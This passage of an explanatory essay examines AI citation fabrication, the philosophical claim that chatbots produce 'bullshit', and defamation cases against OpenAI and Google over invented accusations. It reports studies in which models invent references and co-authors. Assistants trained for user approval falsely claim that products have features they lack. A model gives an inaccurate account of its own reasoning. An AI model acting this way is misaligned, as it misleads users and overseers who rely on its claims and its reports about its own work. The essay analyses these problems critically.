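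Many of the real references were also partly invented. In the verifiable group, the journal was right in 97.1% of references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. The models usually named the first author correctly and made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at finding real papers, but Claude Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. If a model can reliably give only the first author, it should write that name followed by "and colleagues".

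In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) treats a wrong detail in a citation as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one. The rule is sensible for a reader who wants to find the paper, but it is lenient about invented co-authors.

Naboulsi also found that the wording of a request matters. He asked 12 versions of openly available models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source, so any reference a model gave would be invented. To check that the last group had no real source, he searched several databases for similar titles and rejected any question that came close to a real work.

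When he asked for citations, fabrication rose sharply in the models that developers had trained further after pretraining. The change was 47.8 percentage points higher than the change in models that had only been pretrained. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so fabrication did not increase just because the models wrote more. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, but the finding is still a useful warning that a user who asks for sources to get a more reliable answer may get more fabrication instead.

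Checks for fabricated references can go wrong. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to look up the references. The model became worse at confirming real works during the study, so he treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits. Topaz and colleagues used a fixed program instead of a language model, but they too acknowledge that a real paper could be missing from all four indexes. In such studies, "fabricated" means that nobody found the work after a careful search.

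### Why the newest models look better in one study than in another

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reached a much more favourable result. They retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from a 2023 study by William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder, in which 55% of the citations in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did.

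Queen and Zou class a finding as expired when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. For fake citations, which started at 55%, that threshold is 11%, so the label alone does not mean the problem has disappeared. But the leading models are well below 11%. The data scientist Stephen Turner, describing the results in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), puts their fabrication rate "at or approaching zero". Invented software packages and false claims in specialist fields have also become less common, but Queen and Zou class those findings only as weakened.

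This seems to conflict with Topaz and colleagues' finding that five models from 2026 invented 35.3% of their references, but the most likely explanation is the difference in task. A model that writes a literature review can choose which papers to cite and keep to the famous ones. Topaz and colleagues asked for one particular missing reference, complete with its identifier. In 50 of their 69 passages, the original reference was a published fabrication, so the model could not succeed by remembering it and had to find a real paper that fitted the sentence. The models were also different, and none that Topaz and colleagues tested came out after May 2026.

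So both results can be right. A leading model in late 2026 seldom invents a reference when it can choose its sources. The evidence is less reassuring for a user who asks for the source of a specific claim, especially an obscure one, with search turned off.

The published record also shows the effect of older and weaker models, and of authors who do not check their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 2025 alone produced 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. According to Tay, a data services librarian at Singapore Management University, an earlier audit by Topaz's group found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million biomedical references. That count is much lower partly because it covers only references with a PubMed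 number. The great majority of references in both audits were real, as one would expect when people write most reference lists themselves or check what a model gives them.

### Real references that do not support the claim

A reference to a real paper can pass all these checks and still be useless if the paper does not support the claim it is cited for. To check this, an evaluator has to split the answer into separate statements, open the source cited for each one and decide whether it supports the statement.

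Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this procedure in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions and used a language model to compare the statements with the cited pages. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements had no support in the pages it cited.

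GPT-4o is now an old model, and the rate of unsupported citations for the best current models is much less certain than their rate of invented references. Topaz and colleagues did not test for support, since several papers may back the same claim and judging them takes expertise. Progress on invented references does not show that citations support their claims, because a model with a search tool can link to real pages and still attach the wrong one to a sentence.

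An unsupported citation is harder to classify than a nonexistent one. Suppose a model correctly remembers that the bridge opened in 1932 and cites a page about the bridge that gives no date. The model has grounds for the year in what it learned, but none for claiming that the page supports it. If the page says "work finished in 1932" and the model writes that the bridge opened that year, it has misread a real source, which is closer to an honest error. Such mistakes were common in the medical literature long before language models. An evaluator has to read the source to tell the two cases apart, and a simple count of unsupported statements combines them.

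### Bad sources, unrecorded knowledge and later excuses

Critics of the evidence view can point out that an answer faithful to a bad source still misleads people. *New sources of inaccuracy* recounts how Google's AI treated an April Fools' item as fact, and people can also plant false documents where a search tool will find them. If having a source were enough, almost any falsehood would be excusable, since nearly every claim appears on some web page.

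Editors and research-integrity officials do not accept just any source, however. Reporters have to verify what they are told, and a scientist who knowingly risks using fabricated data may be reckless. An evaluator of AI can likewise ask whether a careful reader would have trusted the page. This brings the evidence view close to Evans and colleagues' negligence standard, except that the evaluator also asks whether the system used the page. If the April Fools' item was obviously a joke, the system judged its source badly but did not invent the item, so a developer would need to teach it to assess sources rather than to stop making things up.

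Knowledge stored in a model's parameters is a more serious difficulty, because using it leaves no entry in a log. The log is empty both when a model correctly names the capital of Australia from memory and when it makes up a birthday. An empty log is decisive only when the claim implies that there should be an entry. "I ran the tests" implies one, and "According to the attached report" implies that someone attached a report, but "The bridge opened in 1932" implies neither. HHS similarly counts missing records against researchers only in particular circumstances.

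A developer could avoid this problem by requiring a document for every factual claim, but the system would then have to withhold a lot that it knows. If learned associations also count as grounds, evaluators have to look for them by questioning the model repeatedly or examining its internals. In such cases, the evidence view defines fabrication clearly but is hard to apply.

A model can also make up its reasons afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The sum was right, but the researchers had traced a different method inside the model, in which one path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. A model asked where it found a date may likewise give a plausible account that does not describe how it produced the date.

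People do this as well. When an editor questioned Blair about his trip to Texas, he described the mother's house in convincing detail, which he could have taken from photographs in the newspaper's archive. A psychologist told Retraction Watch that her paper contained false references because she had accidentally submitted the wrong draft. She had used AI tools while drafting and had kept some doubtful references to verify later. Her account may well be true, but an editor would want to see the draft she meant to send, with evidence that it existed before anyone complained.

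The remedy is to rely on records made before the claim. HHS tells universities to secure a researcher's records, whenever possible, before or when they notify the researcher of the allegation. This gives the researcher less opportunity to create or alter evidence. With an AI system, a reviewer can check the log to see whether the model opened the archive page before or after it gave the date.

Even the right order does not prove that the model relied on the page. It might have settled on 1931 at the start, then searched until it found a page with that year to cite. An evaluator can test for this by running the model again with a different year on the page. If the answer changes to match, it was probably based on the page. If the model still answers 1931 and cites the page, the answer did not depend on what the page said.

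## The view that language models cannot make honest errors

It makes sense to change the year on the archive page and see whether the answer changes too only if some of a model's answers rest on evidence and others do not. Sceptics doubt this, arguing that a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process and aims at neither truth nor falsehood, so it can neither make an honest error nor lie. According to *Learning from AI’s Bullshit*, a University of Kent post about a research project, many philosophers have argued that AI output is better understood as "bullshit".

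### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005), which uses it for statements made without concern for the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter has some other purpose, such as seeming well informed. For example, a dinner guest who wants to impress the others might say that a local bridge opened in 1932 without knowing or caring whether it did.

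Such a statement can be true. *On Bullshit*, The New Republic's review of the book, explains that the speaker would have said the same thing if it had been false. Frankfurt's concept therefore treats C and D alike, as the definition of fabrication does. But bullshit and fabrication are not quite the same, because a bullshitter's claim can have grounds. A salesman may have a laboratory report showing that his hats block ultraviolet light, but he is still bullshitting if he would have made the claim without it.

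### Soft and hard bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied Frankfurt's idea to language models in a 2024 paper called *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its sentences, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it cannot intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and it was designed to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it.

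Hicks and his colleagues call this "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The hard kind is closer to Frankfurt's own definition, since he wrote that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). Hicks and his colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They think it may also produce hard bullshit, because its function is to seem like a normal conversation partner, but they accept that this depends on controversial views about minds.

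They reject the word "hallucination" because hallucinating means misperceiving something, and a language model doesn't perceive anything. The word also suggests that something unusual happens when the model is wrong, though the process is the same as when it is right. They raise the same objection to "confabulation". They also worry that talk of hallucination encourages developers to correct a model's "perceptions" by connecting it to a database, and lets companies blame the model for its errors.

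Their evidence that databases don't solve the problem comes from 2023 chatbots. Queen and Zou found that leading models now rarely invent a citation when they can choose their own sources, so the practical warning is more outdated than the philosophical argument.

### The polite liar

Hicks and his colleagues trace the problem to next-word prediction. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) blames a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer a complete, confident answer to "I don't know", the model learns to sound sure.

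In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that the model had no access to the current time, it agreed and apologised. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference", meaning that the reward depends on how reliable an answer seems rather than on the evidence for it.

The claim that training for approval makes a model indifferent to truth is plausible but too broad. People who know the right answer, or look it up, can reward it, and DeVilling acknowledges that Anthropic includes truthfulness among its training principles. The effect depends on who gives the approval and what they can check.

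### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested the effect of approval directly by comparing small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for customers who wanted a particular feature, such as a television with an OLED screen. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left this unclear.

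The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information said | Before training for approval | After training for approval |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is closest to answer C, because the assistant claimed a feature it had no information about. The bottom row is closer to E. Users liked the result, and more than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top rating.

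Liang and colleagues also devised a "Bullshit Index" (BI), which measures how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs. To estimate a belief, they put the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and recorded *p*, the probability it gave to "true". They then recorded whether it claimed in conversation that the statement was true. The index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*s* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

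Here *m*₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, *m*₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, *s* is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. The result *r* is a correlation between −1 and 1.

Suppose three speakers give four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%.

| Speaker | Claims about the four statements | *r* | BI |
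|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Systematic liar | False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |

The liar scores as low as the sincere speaker because what each claims depends on what each believes. This matches Frankfurt's point that liars have to keep track of the truth.

Training for approval raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its commitment to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it. Their models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded customer satisfaction before the customer could discover a false claim. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can weaken the link between what a model believes and what it asserts, but it doesn't show how weak that link is in current products.

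They also report an index close to 1 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but this is weak evidence for the sceptics' view. They calculated the index only from cases in which the assistant had a defect to disclose, so the right answer was always the same, and a correlation is a poor guide under those conditions.

Despite its title, *Machine Bullshit* does not support the view that models cannot make honest errors. Liang and colleagues say their index separates "honest-mistake hallucinations", in which a model faithfully reports a wrong belief, from "bullshit hallucinations", in which it disregards its beliefs.

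### Does training make a model indifferent to truth?

The sceptics' argument has four premises:

1. Developers train language models to produce likely or pleasing text, not true text.
2. A system trained in this way is indifferent to truth.
3. The same process produces its true and false sentences, so none of them has better grounds than another.
4. An honest error requires a speaker who is trying to say something true.

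The first premise describes some training but not all of it. OpenAI, for example, rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks. Prediction can also favor truth indirectly. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find north. The most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

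Hicks and his colleagues accept that likely text may be true more often than chance. They reply that good human bullshit also contains some truth, and that being accurate is different from caring about accuracy. But Frankfurt's test for indifference to truth is whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it had been false. Before the shopping assistant was trained for approval, it claimed the feature in 87.5% of cases when the product had it and 11.8% when the product lacked it, so it usually would not have made the claim if it had been false. After the training, it usually would have. The model predicted the next word both before and after the training, so next-word prediction alone does not make a system indifferent by this test.

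A sceptic can object that responding to the truth is not the same as caring about it. But a pocket calculator doesn't care about truth either, and nobody calls its sums bullshit. Hicks and his colleagues could answer that engineers design calculators to be right and chatbots to be convincing. That distinction is fair, but it makes the charge of bullshit depend on what each developer trained the model for, which developers can change, rather than on the model's lack of a mind.

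Routledge also objects to the word "bullshit" because bullshit needs an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack. An actor rehearsing a play, for example, is indifferent to whether the lines are true but is not bullshitting. The term "soft bullshit" avoids this objection because it does not require such a motive, but it also loses much of the moral criticism that made Frankfurt's word forceful.

### Can one process produce claims with different grounds?

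The third premise matters most in this dispute because it would rule out even a distinction that doesn't involve honesty. A language model does calculate a likely next word both when it copies a date from a page and when it invents one, but that description is so general that it leaves out what the answer depended on. A person likewise uses the same brain and vocabulary to remember a date and to make one up.

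Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, its answer depended on its internal representation of Texas, but its claim that Michael Batkin plays chess had no comparable fact behind it. Other researchers have found that some errors involve the same internal process as factual recall, while others do not. So the process behind an answer can differ in ways that matter, even though the model produces every answer one word at a time.

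Hicks and his colleagues would say that a document only changes the probabilities of the next words, and that the model does not treat it as evidence. An answer can indeed depend on a text that gives no grounds for it. A model might answer 1931 only because the user's question hinted at that year. To count as grounds, the text has to bear on when the bridge opened, as an archive page does, unlike a hint from someone who doesn't know. An evaluator can check this without deciding whether the model understands what evidence is.

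### Does an honest error need an intention to tell the truth?

Ordinary usage supports the sceptics on the last premise. People call a mistake "honest" when the person who made it was sincere, and sincerity seems to require a mind. The definition used for the bridge, however, requires only grounds and suitable confidence.

DeVilling provides a way to defend that weaker requirement. An evaluator can compare how firmly a system asserts something with the evidence it had, without attributing mental states to it. Under this standard, "The capital of France is Paris" passes, but a promise that a package will arrive on Tuesday fails if the system had no tracking data. DeVilling agrees with the sceptics that training makes models indifferent to truth, but the standard still separates A from C.

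If an error counts as honest whenever it is based on real evidence, then a thermometer left in the sun makes an honest error, because it gives the wrong air temperature based on a real measurement. It would be strange to call a thermometer honest. Anyone who finds the word equally strange for a language model could say "grounded error" instead. A developer would still know whether to correct the source or the system, and the term wouldn't imply that the system deserves credit for sincerity.

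### Do language models believe or assert anything?

Some philosophers think that systems without human minds can have beliefs, in which case even the stronger sense of "honest" could apply to them. The best-known basis for this view is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which allows us to describe a system as believing and wanting things when doing so helps to predict and explain its behavior. Liang and colleagues take a similar approach when they speak of a model's "effective belief", and MASK treats a consistent answer given without pressure as a belief.

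Hicks and his colleagues also use Dennett's idea, but to support the charge of hard bullshit. They argue that we predict ChatGPT badly if we suppose it wants to tell the truth, and better if we suppose it wants to seem like a person. This argument creates a problem for them, because if predictive success justifies attributing that want to a model, it can also justify attributing a belief about a product or a bridge. The shopping experiment supports attributing such beliefs, since the model's answers to multiple-choice questions helped show what approval had changed.

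Sceptics can reply that those answers are just more text. The probability a model gives to "true" on a multiple-choice question comes from the same next-word calculation as its sales pitch, and may change with the wording of the question. That is a good objection to treating one such probability as a belief. It is weaker when the answers to many differently worded questions agree and also predict what the model does on other tasks. Even then, a sceptic may say that a belief must aim at truth, and that an internal record can be useful without doing so. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because it is about what "belief" means.

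DeVilling argues that a model makes an assertion when it outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM", because it presents the time as something it is in a position to know and leads the user to rely on it. A sceptic can answer that asserting something means taking responsibility for it, which a model cannot do. Both can be partly right, since the sentence works as an assertion for the reader even if only a human or a company can be held responsible for it.

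### If the sceptics are right

Even if language models cannot make honest errors, the people who build and use them can. Suppose a developer tests its model on thousands of questions about dates, finds that it almost never invents one, and publishes the result. If the model then gives answer C, the developer has made an honest error about its product. The error would not be honest if the developer knew that the model often invents dates but advertised it as a reference work.

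Users can also be at fault. Hicks and his colleagues describe a student who hands in a ChatGPT essay without caring whether it is true. They call the student the bullshitter and the program a "bullshit machine". A guidebook author who checked the model's date against a normally reliable archive before copying it would have made an honest error, even if the model had invented the date and the archive happened to contain the same mistake.

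This approach makes it harder for a company to blame its product's hallucinations on somebody else. But it can leave nobody responsible for a particular sentence. For example, neither the developer nor a user who asked in good faith claimed that the bridge opened on 14 May 1931. One solution is to make the company that offers the chatbot responsible for what the chatbot tells the public, as a newspaper is for its articles.

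The company would then need to know which product is safer to offer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* compares models only by their behavior and makes no claim about inner self-knowledge, so a sceptic could use its scores without attributing honesty to any model. The developer would still have to distinguish A from C to repair a model, because they need different remedies.

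## How courts separate careless error from invention

Courts already decide when a newspaper is liable for a false article, and people have begun asking them to do the same for chatbots. A judge has to rule on particular statements and give reasons, so these cases test in practice whether anyone can tell honest error from fabrication.

### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade fault by what the speaker knew or should have known. The table shows four levels of fault, using the example of a newspaper that wrongly reports that a customer has sued a builder for fraud.

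| Level | What the builder has to show | How the error might have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | The report was false and damaging | The reporter checked the court register, but a clerk had entered the wrong name |
| Negligence | A reasonably careful newspaper would have avoided the error | The reporter confused two builders with similar names, and nobody checked |
| Recklessness | The newspaper seriously doubted the report but printed it anyway | The editor suspected that the source was lying |
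| Knowledge | The newspaper knew the report was false | The reporter had read the register and knew there was no lawsuit |

American libel law once required no proof of fault. A newspaper that printed a damaging statement could lose unless it proved that the statement was true. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a case about a civil rights advertisement. The advertisement said that students in Montgomery, Alabama, had sung "My Country, 'Tis of Thee", when they had sung the national anthem, and wrongly said that armed police had ringed their campus. The newspaper could have found the errors by checking its own files, but the court considered its failure to do so negligence at most. It ruled that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term is misleading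 because, as an appeals court explained in a ruling available on the legal website Justia, it refers to the defendant's attitude to the truth rather than to the plaintiff.

The Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) involved a private person, Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer. A magazine had falsely called him a communist, and its editor had not checked the claim. The court allowed states to let private people win by proving negligence, but not to impose liability without any fault. A builder can therefore win damages for a careless falsehood in cases where a senator may not.

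### Honest belief in Derry v Peek

The English law of fraud depends more directly on belief. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a Plymouth tramway company had said in its prospectus that it had the right to use steam power. It still needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department, but the directors assumed they would get it. The Board refused, the company failed, and a shareholder sued the directors for deceit. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found for the directors because they had honestly believed what they wrote.

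Lord Herschell, one of the judges, explained that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. He added that people who don't care have no real belief in what they say. His test matches the stronger rule in the debate about belief, "state only what you believe". A person who invented a date to sell something could commit fraud even without believing the date was wrong.

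Herschell thought an unreasonable belief could still be honest, but if a claim had no reasonable basis at all, a court might conclude that the speaker had never believed it. The evidence behind a claim therefore matters as a clue to the speaker's state of mind. In 1890 Parliament decided that honest belief was not enough for company directors and made them liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them.

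### Why invention counts against a person

The US Supreme Court uses evidence in much the same way. *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) concerned Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana who read a union member's sworn answers on television. One answer falsely implied that a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, had taken money from the union's local president. St. Amant had no personal knowledge of the matter and had not checked the claim with others in the union office.

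The court nevertheless ruled for St. Amant. To prove recklessness, Thompson had to show that St. Amant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the accusation, not just that a sensible person would have investigated first. Nothing suggested that St. Amant had such doubts. He had known the union member for eight months, had confirmed other parts of the man's story and thought the man was putting himself in danger by speaking out. St. Amant's mistake resembles answer A.

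The court recognised that this test could reward publishers for staying ignorant, so it added that a defendant cannot win just by claiming good faith. Such a claim is unlikely to persuade if the defendant made the story up, took it entirely from an unverified anonymous telephone call, or published something so improbable that only a reckless person would have circulated it. Publishing despite obvious reasons to distrust a source can also show recklessness.

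Justice Abe Fortas dissented because he thought St. Amant had a duty to check such a serious accusation. He would have protected St. Amant only if he had checked it in good faith. The justices disagreed about how much care an honest speaker must take, but both sides would have condemned a candidate who invented the payment.

Courts can use the difference between error and invention when they judge people, because invention is strong evidence that a person knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This inference depends on people knowing what they have made up, but when a language model invents a story, perhaps nobody at the company that built it knows the story exists.

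Fraud and libel both require a false statement, so a claim over an invented answer that happens to be true, like answer D, would fail however badly the speaker behaved.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, and he sued OpenAI for libel in Georgia.

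Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, describes three independent reasons, each sufficient to defeat the claim:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, had seen its warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.
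2. Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, whether the standard was negligence or actual malice.
3. Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked for the retraction that punitive damages required.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make errors. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Cason replied that this would amount to liability without fault, because OpenAI would be liable for any damaging error no matter how much care it took. To prove negligence, Walters had to show what precautions a reasonable company would have taken and that OpenAI had fallen short, but he offered no evidence of either.

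The claim of actual malice failed for a similar reason. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that this particular answer would probably be false. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters called no expert to contradict him.

The accusation was a fabrication by any definition, yet Cason found no fault in OpenAI. These conclusions are consistent because she was judging the company, not the model. Her ruling does not establish that fabrication by a chatbot is always blameless. It comes from a single trial court, and a plaintiff with real losses and an expert witness might have done better.

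### When a company knows that its product invents things

Cason's distinction between knowing that a product makes errors and knowing that a particular statement is false is sound but limited. Every newspaper publisher knows that the paper will print some errors next year, but people don't generally consider each error reckless for that reason.

A reporter who invents stories is a closer comparison, however. Suppose an editor learns that a reporter made up one of their 20 articles last year, and keeps printing the reporter's work without checking it. The editor doesn't know which of the next articles will be false, but has an obvious reason to doubt all of them. Under *St. Amant*, that could be evidence of recklessness.

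AI companies can reply that an editor can read 20 articles, but no company can read millions of private conversations before users do. This is a good argument against requiring them to check every statement, but a weaker one against requiring a precaution that works on many statements at once, such as making the model search before it accuses a named person of a crime. A plaintiff could measure how often the model invents such accusations, compare that rate with those of rival models, and ask why the company had not adopted a precaution that its rivals used. This is close to the standard for negligent falsehoods that Evans and colleagues proposed.

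Goldman's blog sees a problem with relying on industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI helps set that practice and will usually meet it, while smaller companies may not be able to afford the same precautions. The blog also warns that if general disclaimers prevent liability, this kind of lawsuit may rarely succeed. Yet a general disclaimer is a much weaker safeguard than a hedge on the doubtful claim.

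### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products repeatedly generated statements accusing him of crimes. His complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, abused an ex-wife who does not exist and taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He says the output also included invented sources for these claims. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

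In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had relied on *Walters*, but Cason decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence. At this earlier stage, Adams had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Both sides agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that he is a public figure, so he will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

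Starbuck's most unusual argument treats the output of Google's AI as a confession. According to the complaint, the output admitted a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives disagree with politically, including Starbuck, and stated that 2,843,917 users had been given false statements about him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly made things up. Adams answered that Google was in effect asking her to assume that the chatbot never told the truth. She thought the system might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately, but left the question for later.

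The confession is still weak evidence, because a model can misdescribe its own workings, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it added numbers. The exact number of users proves little unless the chatbot had access to usage records, since models tend to invent exact figures. Google also suspects that manipulative prompts produced the confession. If the full conversation and Google's records don't support the confession, a jury would have little reason to treat it as evidence of what anyone at Google knew.

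Starbuck's other argument is more conventional. He complained publicly about Google's Bard chatbot in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him before resigning. Google's legal department then received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. If the letters identified the same accusations, and the people responsible could have stopped them but did nothing, Google would be in a very different position from OpenAI in *Walters*. But neither side gave Adams the letters, so she did not know which statements they covered.

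Adams also wrote that the invented sources could support a finding of actual malice, because courts have treated a fabricated story as evidence of it. This applies the reasoning in *St. Amant* to a machine, where it is least secure. An invented source is good evidence against a journalist, who must have known it didn't exist, but much weaker evidence against Google's employees, who may never have seen it.

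Under Adams's opinion, Starbuck will have to prove actual malice in the particular people at Google who were responsible for the statements, and cannot attribute it to the company as a whole. Adams did not decide who those people are. She noted that a team builds and manages such a system, and she was not convinced that the team excludes the legal department.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, can make a stronger case that it lost money. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. The government had never sued Wolf River, but according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

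The company sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. In a letter accompanying the complaint, it put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to a federal court, but The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled in January 2026 that it had acted too late. The case returned to the state court without Bryan deciding anything about fault.

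Wolf River should have to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses if the court treats it as a private figure. The case could then address what a reasonable AI company does to avoid inventing accusations, a question Walters left unanswered for lack of evidence.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has reached a different result without deciding that Google was careless. Two related publishing companies in Munich complained about AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for the publishers' online shop, and the summary for that search began with "Yes". It said the business was known for dubious practices, connected it with other firms and warned of subscription traps. One source it cited, a law firm's article about other firms, never mentioned the publishers.

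Munich Regional Court I (2026) treated the summaries as Google's own statements, mainly because they put the results in new words and a new structure, including advice on what customers should do, and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other firms. Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, so the court held Google responsible for the output.

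Google argued that readers could see the links and knew they should check them. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. The summary was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. Cason had given OpenAI's warnings far more weight, but she was considering one reader who knew ChatGPT's weaknesses, while the Munich court was considering the general public.

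The publishers asked for an order to stop the statements, which German law allows against anyone who causes an unlawful interference, whether or not they were at fault. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. A claim for damages would generally require proof of intent or negligence, so the ruling does not make Google pay for every falsehood its AI produces.

Google also asked the court to apply the rule for ordinary search results, which requires it to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court refused because Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting the websites, and because the publishers might otherwise have no remedy, since the linked websites had not made the accusations. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint. The publishers had complained by email and through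 Google's online form, and Google had still not compared the summary with its sources.

The distinction between error and invention mattered in one part of the judgment. The court treated the phrase about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. It then asked whether the opinion was a conclusion from true facts or had been made up. Because the supposed connection with the other firms was false, the court held that the opinion deserved less protection. It deserved even less because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed no one's conviction. Sceptics who deny that language models believe anything would agree with that description, which counted against the company in this case.

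Whether the AI had a source made little difference for factual claims. The summary said, for example, that the publishers kept demanding payment from customers who had already paid. Some of these claims may have come from customer reviews, but Google had not shown that the reviews were true, so the court prohibited the claims as well. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a statement that they worked with a debt collection company. The statement was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

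The order is preliminary. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it would appeal, so a higher court may still take a different view.

### The company's state of mind, not the model's

The four cases ask different questions about the company, but none requires the judge to decide what the model believed.

| Case | Basis of the claim | Position |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Negligence or actual malice at OpenAI | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
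| *Starbuck v. Google* | Actual malice in the people responsible at Google | Adams allowed the case to continue in July 2026 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Defamation; no ruling on fault in the January 2026 decision | Returned to the state court in January 2026 |
| Munich publishers v. Google | An unlawful statement attributable to Google, without fault | Preliminary order against Google in May 2026; Google plans to appeal |

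A model can therefore invent a claim completely without its maker being at fault, as Cason found in *Walters*. A maker can also be at fault when its model makes an honest error. Suppose a company learns that a web page falsely accuses a builder of fraud, but lets its chatbot go on repeating the accusation. The chatbot's answer would be an honest error because it accurately repeats a source, as in answer A. The company's conduct could still amount to actual malice, because the people responsible know that the accusation is false.

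The distinction still matters when a court judges whether a company took reasonable care. The court needs to know whether the chatbot repeated a bad source or invented the accusation, because the two call for different precautions, even when the false statement is the same.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

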